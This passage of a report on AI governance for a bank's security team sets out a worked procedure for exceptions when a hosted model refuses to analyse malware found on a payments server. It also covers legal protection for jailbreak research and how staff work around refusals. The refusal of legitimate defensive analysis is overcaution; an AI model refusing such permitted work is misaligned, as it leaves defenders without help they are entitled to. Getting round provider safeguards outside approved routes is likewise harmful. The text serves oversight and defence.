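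| Suspended accounts | Give a named person authority to shut the model down without asking first |

Isolation matters most when the model runs as an agent, because an agent with a production password can delete a database, whereas a bad explanation of a script can mislead an analyst. The logs also need protection, because they will contain malicious code, customers' details and possibly working credentials.

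Talos argues that safeguards for security teams should be under the organisation's control, not the provider's. But a security team under pressure has a strong incentive to set loose limits for itself, so the people who use the model shouldn't also write its rules. At the bank, the head of security could propose the rules and the risk or compliance department could approve them, with any change recorded. The model can still have limits, because most incident responders need it to explain malware, not to comply with every request.

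### An exception for one incident

No list of approved tasks will cover every case, so staff also need a way to request exceptions. The consultancy Gend's *Trusted Access for Cyber* suggests a baseline access tier for everyone, a second tier for verified defenders with manager approval, and a small restricted tier with extra monitoring. The restricted tier includes "break-glass" access, which users can open immediately in an emergency but must justify afterwards.

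A manager can grant an exception that lets an employee use a different model or share a particular file with it. The employee should then do the work on a model that the bank has already tested. An exception should never authorise a jailbreak of a hosted model, because a manager can't waive the provider's usage policy.

Suppose the bank finds an unknown program on a payments server at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The malware analyst on duty asks the approved hosted model what the program does, and a filter blocks the request. The bank has vetted access, so the analyst first checks that the setting is on and that the chosen model supports it. This takes two minutes and makes an exception unnecessary if a wrong setting caused the block. In this case the setting is on and the model supports it, but the model still refuses.

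At 2:10 the analyst fills in a short form to request access to the open-weight model on the bank's isolated server, giving the incident number, the refused request, the reason for the work and the files involved. The duty incident manager confirms that the incident is real, that the file came from the bank's own machine and that the analyst is on the list of trained users. At 2:20 the manager approves analysis of this one program, forbids any contact with outside systems and limits access to 24 hours. If the manager hadn't answered within fifteen minutes, the analyst could have opened access without approval, which would have alerted the head of security.

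The software ends the access automatically at 2:20 on Monday morning. If the investigation is still going on, the analyst asks for an extension, which requires another approval. Emergency permissions without a fixed end tend to become permanent because nobody remembers to cancel them.

On Wednesday, a reviewer who wasn't involved in the incident compares the log with what the manager approved. Suppose the log contains 60 prompts, 57 about the program and three about a server address found inside it that belongs to another company. The reviewer checks whether the analyst only asked what the address was or also sent an agent to probe it. Asking is ordinary analysis, even if it should have been on the form, but probing the server would have broken the terms of the exception and perhaps the law.

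The bank also reports the refusal to the provider. For Daybreak, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and a short redacted description of the task, and tells customers not to send secrets or other people's confidential data. If the same team needs an exception every week, the bank should change the team's standing access, because staff who must follow the exception procedure for routine work will soon start looking for a way around it.

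### Legal protection for good-faith research

An analyst who studies malware found on their employer's server rarely needs special legal protection. The law is less certain for people who test AI models, for example by looking for jailbreaks so the provider can fix them.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy covers people who test for or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. It doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough on its own to justify a federal charge. But the department can change the policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from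 suing.

It also doesn't fully fit AI research. A researcher who checks whether a model gives biased answers or dangerous medical advice may not be looking for a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024, researchers asked for this kind of work to be exempted from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their platforms and that an exemption wouldn't solve them.

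The main practical risk is that a provider can close a researcher's account for breaking its usage policy, even if the work is not a crime. The safest protection is the provider's permission. A researcher can get this through a scheme such as Anthropic's on HackerOne, but it covers only testing that stays within the scheme's rules. Vetted access does not give the same permission, because members must still follow Anthropic's usage policy in full.

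Joining a programme can increase an organisation's legal exposure. Under terms from August 2026, customers in Trusted Access for Cyber must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, and the liability limits in the customer's main contract don't apply. A bank's lawyers should read these terms before its penetration testers apply. Outside the US, the law on security research varies. The UK, for example, passed its Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a specific defence for security researchers.

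### Whether approved routes reduce workarounds

OpenAI's completion rates measure refusals, not what users do afterwards. In describing its programme, neither company says whether approved customers stopped rewording requests or taking them to other models. The case for self-hosted models in Talos and the post-mortem rests largely on what happened at Hugging Face. The team there had no tested fallback, so the incident can't show what a prepared team would have done.

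Indirect evidence suggests that approved routes would have some effect on workarounds. In Kirlappos and colleagues' study, some employees borrowed accounts because official access was slow. People like them might wait ten minutes for an exception but not two weeks for Red Team Access. Approved routes will probably help most with people who already want to follow the rules and do little about the much larger amount of shadow AI that has nothing to do with refusals.

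Approved routes could also encourage workarounds. An analyst who has used a model with few refusals may find the ordinary one harder to tolerate after the exception expires. A bank could test this by giving half of its security teams access to the less restrictive model a month before the rest, then comparing how often each group resends refused requests to another model or uploads files to an unapproved service. Staff in the first group might share their access with the second, and a few dozen people would produce only a rough answer. The bank could also survey both groups anonymously about their use of AI on personal phones.
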